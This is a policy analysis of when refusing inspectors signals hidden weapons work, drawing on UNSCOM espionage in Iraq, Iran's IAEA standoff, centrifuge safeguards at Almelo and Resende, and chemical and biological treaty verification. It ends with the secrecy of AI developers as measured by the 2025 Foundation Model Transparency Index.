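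UNSCOM began eavesdropping on Iraq's security services after Husayn Kamil's defection in 1995 showed how much they had hidden. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners, and Rolf Ekeus, then head of UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq, recorded the security forces' coded traffic, and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States. The intercepts included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide things. Decoding them took too long to help with a search in progress, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq concealed material.

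The United States took over the operation in March 1998. According to TIME, agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff and hid automatic listening devices, which transmitted what they picked up by satellite to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. Only Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could see the results. The United States gave them what it considered relevant to weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. UNSCOM had no way to check what was withheld, though at one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans let them inspect the raw material.

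According to Gellman (1999), American agencies ran a second operation and concealed it from UNSCOM's leaders. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove to the sites to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, with Iraq's consent. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations that could intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, and placed some of the stations near important military communication points. The messages had almost nothing to do with forbidden weapons, and one inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

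The evidence for the scanner operation is very good, because American officials confirmed it. The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from unnamed government employees and classified documents, and Ekeus doubted the claim. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. Gellman's sources said the CIA had told Duelfer about the antennas but not Ekeus or Butler. They also said officials had weighed the risk of discrediting international inspections and accepted it because discovery seemed unlikely.

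### What officials conceded and denied

Allegations that UN inspectors had helped the United States spy on Iraq appeared in the press on 6 January 1999, three weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed the country. Gellman (1999) reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped American eavesdropping. The same day, Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, reported that one aim was to track Saddam's movements. Annan's spokesman replied that he had no evidence of any kind that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence (United Nations, 1999). Asked whether his inspectors were spies, Butler answered "Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL.

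The American position changed within days. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials first called the intelligence they had received a byproduct of the inspectors' work. By 8 January they had confirmed the radio intercepts, but said they were meant to help UNSCOM and that any further information was a bonus. They blamed Iraq for using the same units to guard Saddam and to hide weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. One high-ranking official told reporters that the United States had not put people on UN teams to act as its agents.

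When Gellman was preparing his 2 March article about the antennas, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House would not repeat that denial to him. After the article appeared, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* Butler told associates that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* reports that Ekeus later accused the United States and other powers of using the inspections for their own ends, including following Saddam's movements.

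### The air strikes of December 1998

UNSCOM withdrew its staff from Iraq just before the American and British bombing began on 16 December. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), the defence analyst William Arkin examined the list of 100 targets. He counted only 13 facilities connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and 49 targets that belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, the secret police and Saddam's guards. The strikes hit the headquarters and computer centre of the Special Security Organization, and individual barracks of the Special Republican Guard.

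Arkin reports that UNSCOM's files on buildings it planned to inspect became the basis for the files that pilots and missile crews used. UNSCOM monitored the suspected missile plants on the list with cameras and had catalogued which of their machines Iraq could not replace. According to the NZ Herald, Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, said that the United States and its allies had bombed some sites only a week after inspectors checked them.

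American officials played down the contribution. One told TIME that the listening devices had provided useful information but helped "only moderately", because the United States was already watching Iraq by many other means. The United States had also bombed some of the same places in 1991, before UNSCOM existed. But American planners had learned a lot about Saddam's protection since then. According to Arkin, the 1991 air campaign hit two installations associated with Saddam's protection, while such sites made up a fifth of the 1998 list.

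An Iraqi official with no weapons to hide could therefore have had a good reason to keep inspectors out of a security headquarters, though the strikes do not show that this was why Iraq refused in any particular case. Given the strikes, American analysts in 2002 should have expected an innocent Iraq to resist inspection of such places quite often, and so should have given its earlier refusals there less weight.

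### New rules for UNMOVIC

The Security Council set up a panel to decide what should follow UNSCOM. In March 1999 the panel recommended employing inspectors directly wherever possible and using inspections only to carry out the Council's resolutions, according to Springer in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel also wanted inspections to be at least as intrusive as before.

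UNMOVIC's plan, published by the United Nations (2000), followed this advice. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries. Most of UNMOVIC's staff were to be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government. UNMOVIC could use government-paid experts only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval. Governments could still provide intelligence, but it had to go through one office or the chairman, and UNMOVIC would give none in return.

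In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*, Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's new chairman, said that its inspectors should look for forbidden weapons, not for Saddam or his anti-aircraft guns. He said he would dismiss any inspector he caught working for another agency. He acknowledged that intelligence services would still learn a little from UNMOVIC, because it would have to tell them what it was interested in. He also pointed out that UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council and had no agreement with Iraq like those that require the IAEA to keep a state's information confidential.

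The new rules protected well against arrangements like the scanner operation, in which UNSCOM had knowingly handed over recordings. They offered less protection against a hidden antenna, because a technician on a UN contract can also work secretly for a government.

### The Soviet objection and the 1987 treaty

One answer to the fear of espionage is to change who the inspectors work for. The United States and the Soviet Union could not do this because each wanted its own people to do the checking, so they limited what the inspectors could see.

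In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the plan as espionage. He had a point, because American planners knew little about where Soviet bases were, and the photographs would have shown their locations. The photographs would also have shown that the Soviet Union had fewer long-range bombers than the Americans feared. In 1956 the United States began flying U-2 planes over Soviet territory without permission.

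The same objection limited the ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963 Soviet negotiators were offering up to three inspections a year on their territory, while the Americans wanted seven. That summer the two governments and Britain settled for a treaty that still permitted underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles broke with this history. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had become more willing to accept inspection, and the Americans had dropped their demand to go anywhere at any time. Inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list, with escorts from the host country. The Americans also stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the Soviets did the same outside an American plant at Magna, Utah. The treaty banned the missiles altogether, so nobody had to count how many remained at secret bases.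 Each government also had to accept whatever inspections it demanded of the other.

If the Soviet Union had objected to inspection only so that it could cheat, narrower terms would have been less likely to win its agreement. Its acceptance of them suggests that it had objected partly because it feared espionage. This is weaker evidence about Khrushchev's motives than about Gorbachev's, because the leaders and their policies had changed along with the terms.

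### Iran since June 2025

Iran's fear is more immediate than the Soviet Union's was, because its enemies have bombed sites it had declared to the IAEA. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for its earlier concealment, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June, according to a Persian text of its latest report on the Iranian news site Tabnak.

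Iranian officials said that the IAEA's findings had prepared the way for the attack, and some accused the agency of passing information to Israel. The timing of the attack helps explain why Iran suspects that the Board's vote gave Israel a pretext, but a government can use a public finding as a pretext without help from spies. Outsiders have not confirmed that the agency passed secrets.

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the agency inspects, under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. On 20 November the agency's Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the location, quantity and form of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran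 declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

In January 2026 the IAEA warned that without access it could not conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. On 28 February a new war began with American and Israeli attacks that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and nuclear facilities came under attack again, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites*, 2026). At a Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access and called it a legal obligation, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

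The most worrying gap concerns uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran could turn into material for weapons fairly quickly. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025, the day of the first attack. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual yardstick. The IAEA doesn't know how much of the stock survived or where it is now.

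Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also urged Iran in the report to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

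Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors could not enter the damaged facilities until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. At that week's Board meeting, Grossi said the only inspections of the past quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Their statement answers a claim that the ruins are too dangerous to enter, but it does not address a claim that inspectors' findings would help the next attack.

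The main facts fit both an innocent and a guilty reading.

| What is known | If Iran mainly fears another attack | If Iran is hiding weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Iran will not disclose the location of its 60% uranium | Disclosure could tell its enemies where to bomb | Secrecy would let it enrich the uranium further |
| Inspectors have not seen the Isfahan plant | Its enemies may not know exactly where it is | It may contain centrifuges and uranium |
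| Iran admits inspectors to Bushehr | A visit to a known power plant reveals little of military use | The visit also reveals little about enrichment |
| Iran wants the war to end first | Information about targets is most dangerous in wartime | Waiting gives it time to work |
| In October Grossi saw no sign of repairs at the bombed sites | Iran may have stopped the work | The work may have moved |

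Iran may also be withholding access as a bargaining chip, since it has tied the inspectors' return to demands on the United States. It could do this whether or not it was working on a bomb.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the bombing may have weakened a refusal as evidence. Suppose that before June 2025, Iran would have refused access to its enrichment plants 90% of the time if it was working on a weapon and 20% of the time if it wasn't. If the prior probability of weapons work was 30%, a refusal would have raised it to about 66%. If the refusal rates after the bombing are 95% and 80%, a refusal raises the same prior only to about 34%. But the attacks may also have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb, which would raise the prior. An analyst could therefore be very worried about Iran while learning little from its refusal. The IAEA claims only that it can't verify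 that Iran has not diverted the material.

### When the espionage motive is credible

A claimed fear of spies is more believable if it has a precedent. The Soviet Union's had one after the U-2 flights, and so did Iraq's, although the public learned the details only after inspections had ended. American spying in Iraq also gave later governments, guilty or innocent, a precedent to cite. The State Department said in 1999 that UNSCOM was a unique case and set no precedent for other inspections. That may be legally correct, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will still remember the spying in Iraq.

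Precedent shows that the fear is reasonable, but not that it explains a refusal. A better test is whether the party accepts neutral inspectors or narrower measures. Iraq's record is mixed. In October 1997 it objected to UNSCOM's American members but still welcomed the IAEA. However, it kept UNMOVIC out for more than two years after the UN had adopted rules meant to exclude spies, so espionage cannot have been its only concern. In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), Ekeus suggested that Iraq was also concerned that the Council was offering to suspend sanctions rather than lift them, which would have made it hard to plan ahead.

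Iran briefly passed this test when it signed the Cairo agreement, but it withdrew from the agreement over a Board resolution. A narrower request might separate the two readings better than a demand to see everything at once. For example, Iran could let inspectors measure the uranium at a place it chose, without revealing where it normally kept it. Refusing that would be harder to explain as fear of bombing, though Iran might still worry that someone would follow the trucks to the storage site.

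Another clue is whether a government resists visits to militarily sensitive sites or to suspected weapons sites. A government that fears spies should resist visits to an air defence headquarters even if nobody suspects that forbidden weapons are there, and should be more relaxed about a suspected warehouse with no military role. A government hiding weapons should care most about the places where they are. Ekeus recalled that Iraq rarely complained about routine monitoring and that confrontations came when inspectors searched sites it had not declared. If Gellman is right that the Americans hid their antennas in the routine monitoring, Iraq resisted searches of suspected sites more than it resisted the actual spying.

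This is weak evidence against Iraq's plea. Iraq apparently did not know about the antennas, and searches of undeclared sites often led to the offices of Saddam's guards, which were both suspected and sensitive. Iran's bombed facilities are also both. The test works only at sites that are one but not the other, and inspectors seldom ask to visit a sensitive site that nobody suspects.

A guilty party can easily claim to fear espionage, so an analyst should give the claim itself almost no weight. The party's response to an offer that would remove the danger is more informative. In the earlier example of high baseline secrecy, 39% of the refusing states are guilty. Suppose inspectors offer these states a narrower inspection that would protect their secrets but still expose most prohibited programs, and 70% of the innocent states and 15% of the guilty ones accept. The share with a program would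 then be about 12% among the states that accept and about 65% among those that refuse again.

Those figures depend on the offer being a real test. If the narrower inspection could not find a program, guilty states would accept it as readily as innocent ones. Innocent states would also refuse it if it still exposed the secrets they were worried about. A state can also be guilty and sincerely afraid of spies, as Iraq may well have been in 1991, so proof that its fear is genuine does not clear it.

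## Trade secrets at inspected plants

A factory owner may fear that inspectors will reveal trade secrets to a competitor. The fear is especially reasonable at plants that enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. A rival could profit from a good centrifuge design, and a government could use it to build a secret plant. But centrifuges that make low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel can also make highly enriched uranium for bombs, so inspectors have good reason to enter the halls that house them.

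### Two hours' notice at centrifuge plants

According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), the IAEA and the owners of centrifuge plants took more than a decade to agree on how much access inspectors would have. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the Dutch plant at Almelo refused to let inspectors into the building. They could work outside, but from there they could not assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

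In 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle how to inspect centrifuge plants without exposing trade secrets. The IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, joined them. The governments disagreed even on whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which developed centrifuges together, also quarrelled. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal over the enrichment plant at Almelo.

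The negotiators made progress by arguing about technical measures instead of principles. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution, listed what inspectors might detect inside a hall: an unreported point for feeding in uranium, a hidden store of it, or pipes rearranged to enrich it further. Gordon and colleagues cut 290 combinations of instruments, locations and purposes down to ten candidate strategies. One idea was for plant staff to carry sealed radiation monitors through the hall while the inspector waited outside. That would have protected the design completely, but the inspector would have needed a way to know where the staff had taken the monitors, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that this was practicable. They offered no similar substitute for looking at the pipes.

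In 1983 the participants agreed to let inspectors into the halls a limited number of times a year, without warning. Operators had to admit them within two hours of a request. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter 2009) explains that the participants thought two hours was long enough to cover proprietary equipment but too short to remove all evidence of illicit work. Inspectors could look at the pipework, check seals and hold a radiation detector against a pipe to measure how enriched the gas inside was. These checks show what a plant is making without revealing how its centrifuges work.

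The rules helped inspectors detect some kinds of misuse better than others. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) lists three things inspectors need to detect: the diversion of declared uranium, the production of extra reactor-grade uranium from undeclared feed, and the production of highly enriched uranium. The Hexapartite participants concentrated on the last because it was the most dangerous. Critics have pointed out that the IAEA does not measure how much each centrifuge can enrich, so an operator could understate a plant's capacity and use the rest to make undeclared reactor fuel. Even the check for highly enriched uranium was sometimes difficult. At Gronau in Germany, inspectors struggled to get a reading because the gas pressure was very low, the pipes were narrow and the visits were short.

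One of the participants gave a clear example of an innocent refusal. Australia ended its centrifuge research in 1983 and then denied the IAEA access to the dismantled parts, saying the technology was proprietary. Over the next ten years it cleaned out the buildings and repeatedly repainted them as part of normal reuse. An outsider might have compared this with the painted floors at Iraq's nuclear sites. In the 1990s Australia gave the IAEA limited access to the parts and let it test a new method of sampling dust in the buildings. According to Laughter, the inspectors easily worked out where the centrifuge work had taken place and how far Australia had enriched uranium, without needing to know the design that Australia was protecting.

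### Brazil's screened centrifuges

Brazil had not taken part in the Hexapartite project, and in 2004 it wanted more protection than two hours' notice would give. It was about to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by its navy. Early that year, IAEA inspectors found some of the equipment hidden behind walls and coverings, according to NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. Brazilian officials admitted covering it and said they were protecting proprietary technology. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that the centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of the usual one, and that Brazil feared it could not shield them in two hours.

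Brazil's past made this explanation harder to accept. Its armed forces had run a secret nuclear program from 1979, outside international inspection, and former President José Sarney later confirmed that they had sought a bomb. Civilian governments ended the weapons work, and Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. By 2004 inspectors were also uncovering Iran's secret enrichment work, so other governments worried about the precedent Brazil would set. *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* quoted James Goodby, a former American nuclear negotiator, as saying that friends and adversaries had to follow the same rules.

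Palmer and Milhollin (2004) made the most detailed case for suspicion in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*. They calculated that Resende, if configured for the purpose, could at first make enough material for five or six warheads a year. They argued that with a screen in place, inspectors could not rule out a connection between the centrifuges and a hidden supply of uranium. Brazil could then stockpile the extra product while inspectors believed that the plant was just inefficient.

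Yet Palmer and Milhollin saw little evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb, and thought it was more likely to be hiding where its centrifuge design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert wanted in Germany for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was some evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Inspectors who saw the machines might recognise a design belonging to Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company. Brazil insisted that its technology was entirely Brazilian. If Palmer and Milhollin were right, Brazil was covering up a theft, and the inference to a weapons program failed at its third step, from having a guilty secret to having the one inspectors were looking for.

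Some experts doubted that Brazil had a valuable trade secret to protect. They told the trade press that Urenco had tried a similar bearing design and dropped it as inefficient. That weakens Brazil's explanation but does not refute it, since a government can overrate its own invention. Palmer and Milhollin also pointed out that the IAEA had long experience of keeping commercial secrets. But a promise of confidentiality may not reassure an owner, because inspectors cannot forget a design they have seen.

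Brazil's science minister, Eduardo Campos, said his country would protect its technology "as all countries in the world do", according to EBC's *Brazil is open to inspection of nuclear facilities* (2004). Secrecy about centrifuges was indeed normal, but the Hexapartite countries had accepted visits to their centrifuge halls, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that the IAEA was inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities at the time. Brazil's permanent screen was unusual by comparison, and therefore somewhat suspicious. The comparison is a little unfair to Brazil, because the Hexapartite countries had written the rules to suit themselves.

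The two sides settled the dispute by testing a narrower form of access. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reports that in October three inspectors toured the plant under Brazil's restrictions to see whether these would impede their work. They reportedly saw the pipes and valves of the centrifuges but not other components. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that on 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, announced an agreement in principle that would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets.

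Under the terms Laughter describes, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first part of the plant but would have to redesign the casings for the rest. Inspectors could arrive essentially unannounced and look at part of the centrifuge hall, but they could not take pictures away. They compared what they saw with reference photographs kept at the plant under an IAEA seal.

| What inspectors could do at Resende | What it could reveal | What it left uncertain |
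|---|---|---|
| Visit the stations where uranium enters and leaves, and see laboratory results | Declared amounts that do not add up | Uranium that enters or leaves somewhere else |
| Compare the visible equipment with the sealed photographs | New or rearranged pipes | Changes behind the covers |
| Wipe surfaces in the hall for dust | Traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level | How much permitted uranium the plant had made |

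The agreement left out one of the Hexapartite checks, radiation measurements inside the hall, but it allowed dust sampling there, which the original Hexapartite rules had not included. At its older pilot plant at Aramar, Brazil allowed dust sampling only outside the centrifuge hall, but let inspectors take extra radiation measurements to make up for what they couldn't see.

These terms answered much of the objection Palmer and Milhollin had published before the agreement. A hidden supply of uranium would need pipes, and inspectors could now see most of them. Inspectors still could not confirm where the bearing design came from, but they did not need to know that to check for weapons work. Brazil could still understate the plant's capacity, as operators could at plants with no covers. Brazil had also not signed an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' access beyond declared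 nuclear material. Laughter attributes its reluctance to a wish to protect its nuclear submarine project. The arrangement at Resende therefore gave much better assurance about that plant than about the rest of the country.

Inspections have continued under these special procedures. In 2025 the joint nuclear inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina, ABACC, held a workshop to train its own and IAEA inspectors to apply them (ABACC 2025). Nobody has shown that the screens hid weapons work, and after more than twenty years of inspections, that explanation looks increasingly unlikely.

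### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The agreement at Resende covered one declared plant whose layout both sides knew. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, needed rules for any building in any member country, including drug laboratories and military bases with no connection to chemical weapons. They adopted managed access for the treaty's challenge inspections. Under managed access, inspectors work within agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. A challenge inspection proceeds in five steps.

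1. A member state names a site and explains its suspicion to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. The suspected state has no right to refuse. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters vote.
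2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The two sides then settle the boundary of the site, while inspectors watch the exits for vehicles that might be carrying away evidence. The host can take up to 108 hours after the team's arrival to let it inside, so a determined cheat has several days to clean up.
3. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It negotiates with the team over which rooms inspectors enter and how they move through the site. It can ask them to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of searching them all, or in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. It can also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain the chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. A laboratory can then report traces of nerve agent without learning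 the recipe for a new drug.
4. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern by other means. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let an inspector look into a closed room from the doorway.
5. The team reports what it found and also assesses how much access and cooperation the host gave. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

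The fourth step is the most important for interpreting a refusal. A host has the right to cover a machine, and doing so does not by itself put the host under suspicion. But if the host then rejects every other way of showing that the machine is unrelated to chemical weapons, it can no longer explain its conduct by the need to protect the machine's design.

No state has tested the rules on managed access in a real dispute. From 1997 until at least the end of 2022, no state requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared retaliation, or worried that an inconclusive search would seem to clear a guilty state. In Syria, where the government used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013, other states relied on fact-finding missions instead. The OPCW's thousands of routine visits to chemical plants show that companies can tolerate inspectors, but they are weak evidence of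 how a state with something to hide would use the rules.

The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. An American refusal under that law would breach the treaty, but it would be weaker evidence of chemical weapons than a refusal by a state that had claimed no such power.

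### The failed protocol on biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to write similar rules and failed. Government experts studied ways to verify the treaty in the early 1990s, and negotiations began in 1995 on a protocol that included declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

American officials objected mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats and that it would expose defence secrets and confidential business information. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, said the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", as Wasil and colleagues quote him. The two objections are compatible, though critics found it odd to call the same inspections both too weak and too intrusive. An inspector might learn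 a great deal about a company's process and still be unable to tell whether its fermenters had ever grown germs for a weapon.

American drug companies especially opposed routine visits made without a specific suspicion. American chemical manufacturers had supported the chemical treaty, but the drug companies had more to lose from a single sample. A few living cells on a swab could give a competitor the microbe a product depended on. The companies also feared for their reputations, since the public might remember an accusation of making germ weapons long after inspectors had withdrawn it.

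Supporters of a protocol pointed to trial inspections that Britain held at a pharmaceutical pilot plant and that Canada and the Netherlands held at a large vaccine factory. Both trials suggested that managed access could protect a plant's commercial secrets, at least when the inspectors were friendly. They could not show that inspectors would catch a cheat, because the hosts were volunteers whom nobody suspected. Opponents could point to the Russian visitors who had mistaken old features of an American drug plant for signs of a weapons capacity. Those visits showed that access may fail to reassure a hostile observer, but there was no neutral inspectorate to judge the findings.

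Government secrets were also at stake. In September 2001 press reports revealed that the United States had been secretly researching defences against germ weapons, including by building a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do it. American officials said the work was legal, but some arms control experts thought it came close to the treaty's limits. A foreign analyst who took the American rejection in July as a sign of a secret program would have been right that secret work existed, but would have had no proof of a prohibited weapon.

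### Naming the secrets in advance

In the Hexapartite rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments decided before any dispute arose what a host could cover and what it had to show. Covering a permitted item was then not suspicious, because innocent and guilty hosts would both do it. Withholding anything else became more suspicious, because the rules already protected the secrets an innocent host was most likely to have.

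Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. In the earlier example of high baseline secrecy, a refusal raises a prior probability of 10% only to 14%. Under agreed rules, every operator covers its bearings, so covering them leaves the probability at 10%. But if only 5% of innocent operators and 40% of guilty ones also refuse the dust samples that the rules require, that refusal raises the probability to 47%, even though fewer guilty operators refuse than before.

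Letting plants cover a list of permitted items works only if the covers cannot hide a violation. A shroud over a bearing is fairly safe, because a plant that makes highly enriched uranium will probably leave traces elsewhere in the hall. Such a list is much harder to draw up for germ weapons, since the microbe and the way a company grows it may be both the trade secret and the evidence.

The timing of a claim also matters. Brazil claimed its exemption in the middle of a dispute, when other governments had reason to wonder whether it had invented the excuse. The dispute ended once the IAEA accepted the covers in November 2004, although the bearings were still hidden. The agreement was probably only part of the reason, since Colin Powell had already expressed American support for Brazil's peaceful nuclear program in early October, before inspectors had seen the pipes.

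## How secretive AI developers normally are

Unlike the owners of centrifuge plants, AI developers have no agreement with inspectors about what they may conceal, so an observer has to work out what they withhold when nobody suspects them of a prohibited program. Surveys of what companies publish show this fairly well for training data and computing power, but hardly at all for unreleased models.

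### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they tell the public about their flagship foundation models, the large models behind many AI products. This is the index's third edition, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported it as current in October 2026.

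The index has 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its later use. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute or add to the results, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

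The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

The average makes frontier developers look more open than they are. The top three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. The three also work on a smaller scale. IBM said one of its Granite models cost $10 million in total, and Writer said its model cost $7 million to $8 million. Without these three, the average falls to about 30.

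For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to prepare reports on their own practices. Seven (30%) agreed, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

70% of these companies turned down a request that did not accuse them of anything. This is probably the closest available measure of how often AI companies refuse requests when they have nothing to hide, but it is a poor guide to how they would treat inspectors. The researchers wanted answers to 100 questions, for publication, within about a month. A company might refuse that and still answer a regulator in confidence. It might also answer all the questions but deny inspectors access to its computers.

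### Are companies becoming more secretive?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may be due to changes in the test. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 did worse in 2025, but the test had changed for them too.

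Better evidence comes from facts that companies disclosed in 2024 and withheld in 2025. AI21 Labs said that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but gave no figure for its newer model. OpenAI named Microsoft's cloud service as its source of computing power, then stopped naming any provider. Meta gave the number and type of its processors, then only the type.

Wan and colleagues connect such changes in disclosure to the field's move from research to commerce. Several companies, including OpenAI, were disclosing less that year. An observer who noticed only OpenAI's change might have suspected that it was hiding something new.

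### Computing power, methods and training data

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Lawmakers often use it to decide which models a rule covers, so a developer could evade such a rule by hiding a training run. Yet only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used in the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the index's nine indicators on computing. Google, Amazon and xAI met only one, by saying they used their own computers.

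Google explained its silence in unusual detail, saying that compute figures, combined with a model's size, its architecture and a summary of its data, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers find weaknesses. This is a good reason to withhold the full set of figures, but a weaker one for withholding total compute alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* explains that the research group Epoch AI can often estimate training compute from a company's hardware and how the company uses it. Those estimates are rough, but they already give competitors some idea of the total.

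Companies are at least as guarded about their methods, which competitors could copy. IBM was the only company in the index to release its model's training code. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer publish the size of several of their largest models.

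Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This may be true of all 27, but an outsider can learn little about any one of them from a reason that covers so many different things.

The companies disclosed least about their training data. Eight of the 13 did not reveal how much data they had used, which languages or subjects it covered, or how an outsider could examine or reproduce it. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press had reported many licensing deals. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model.

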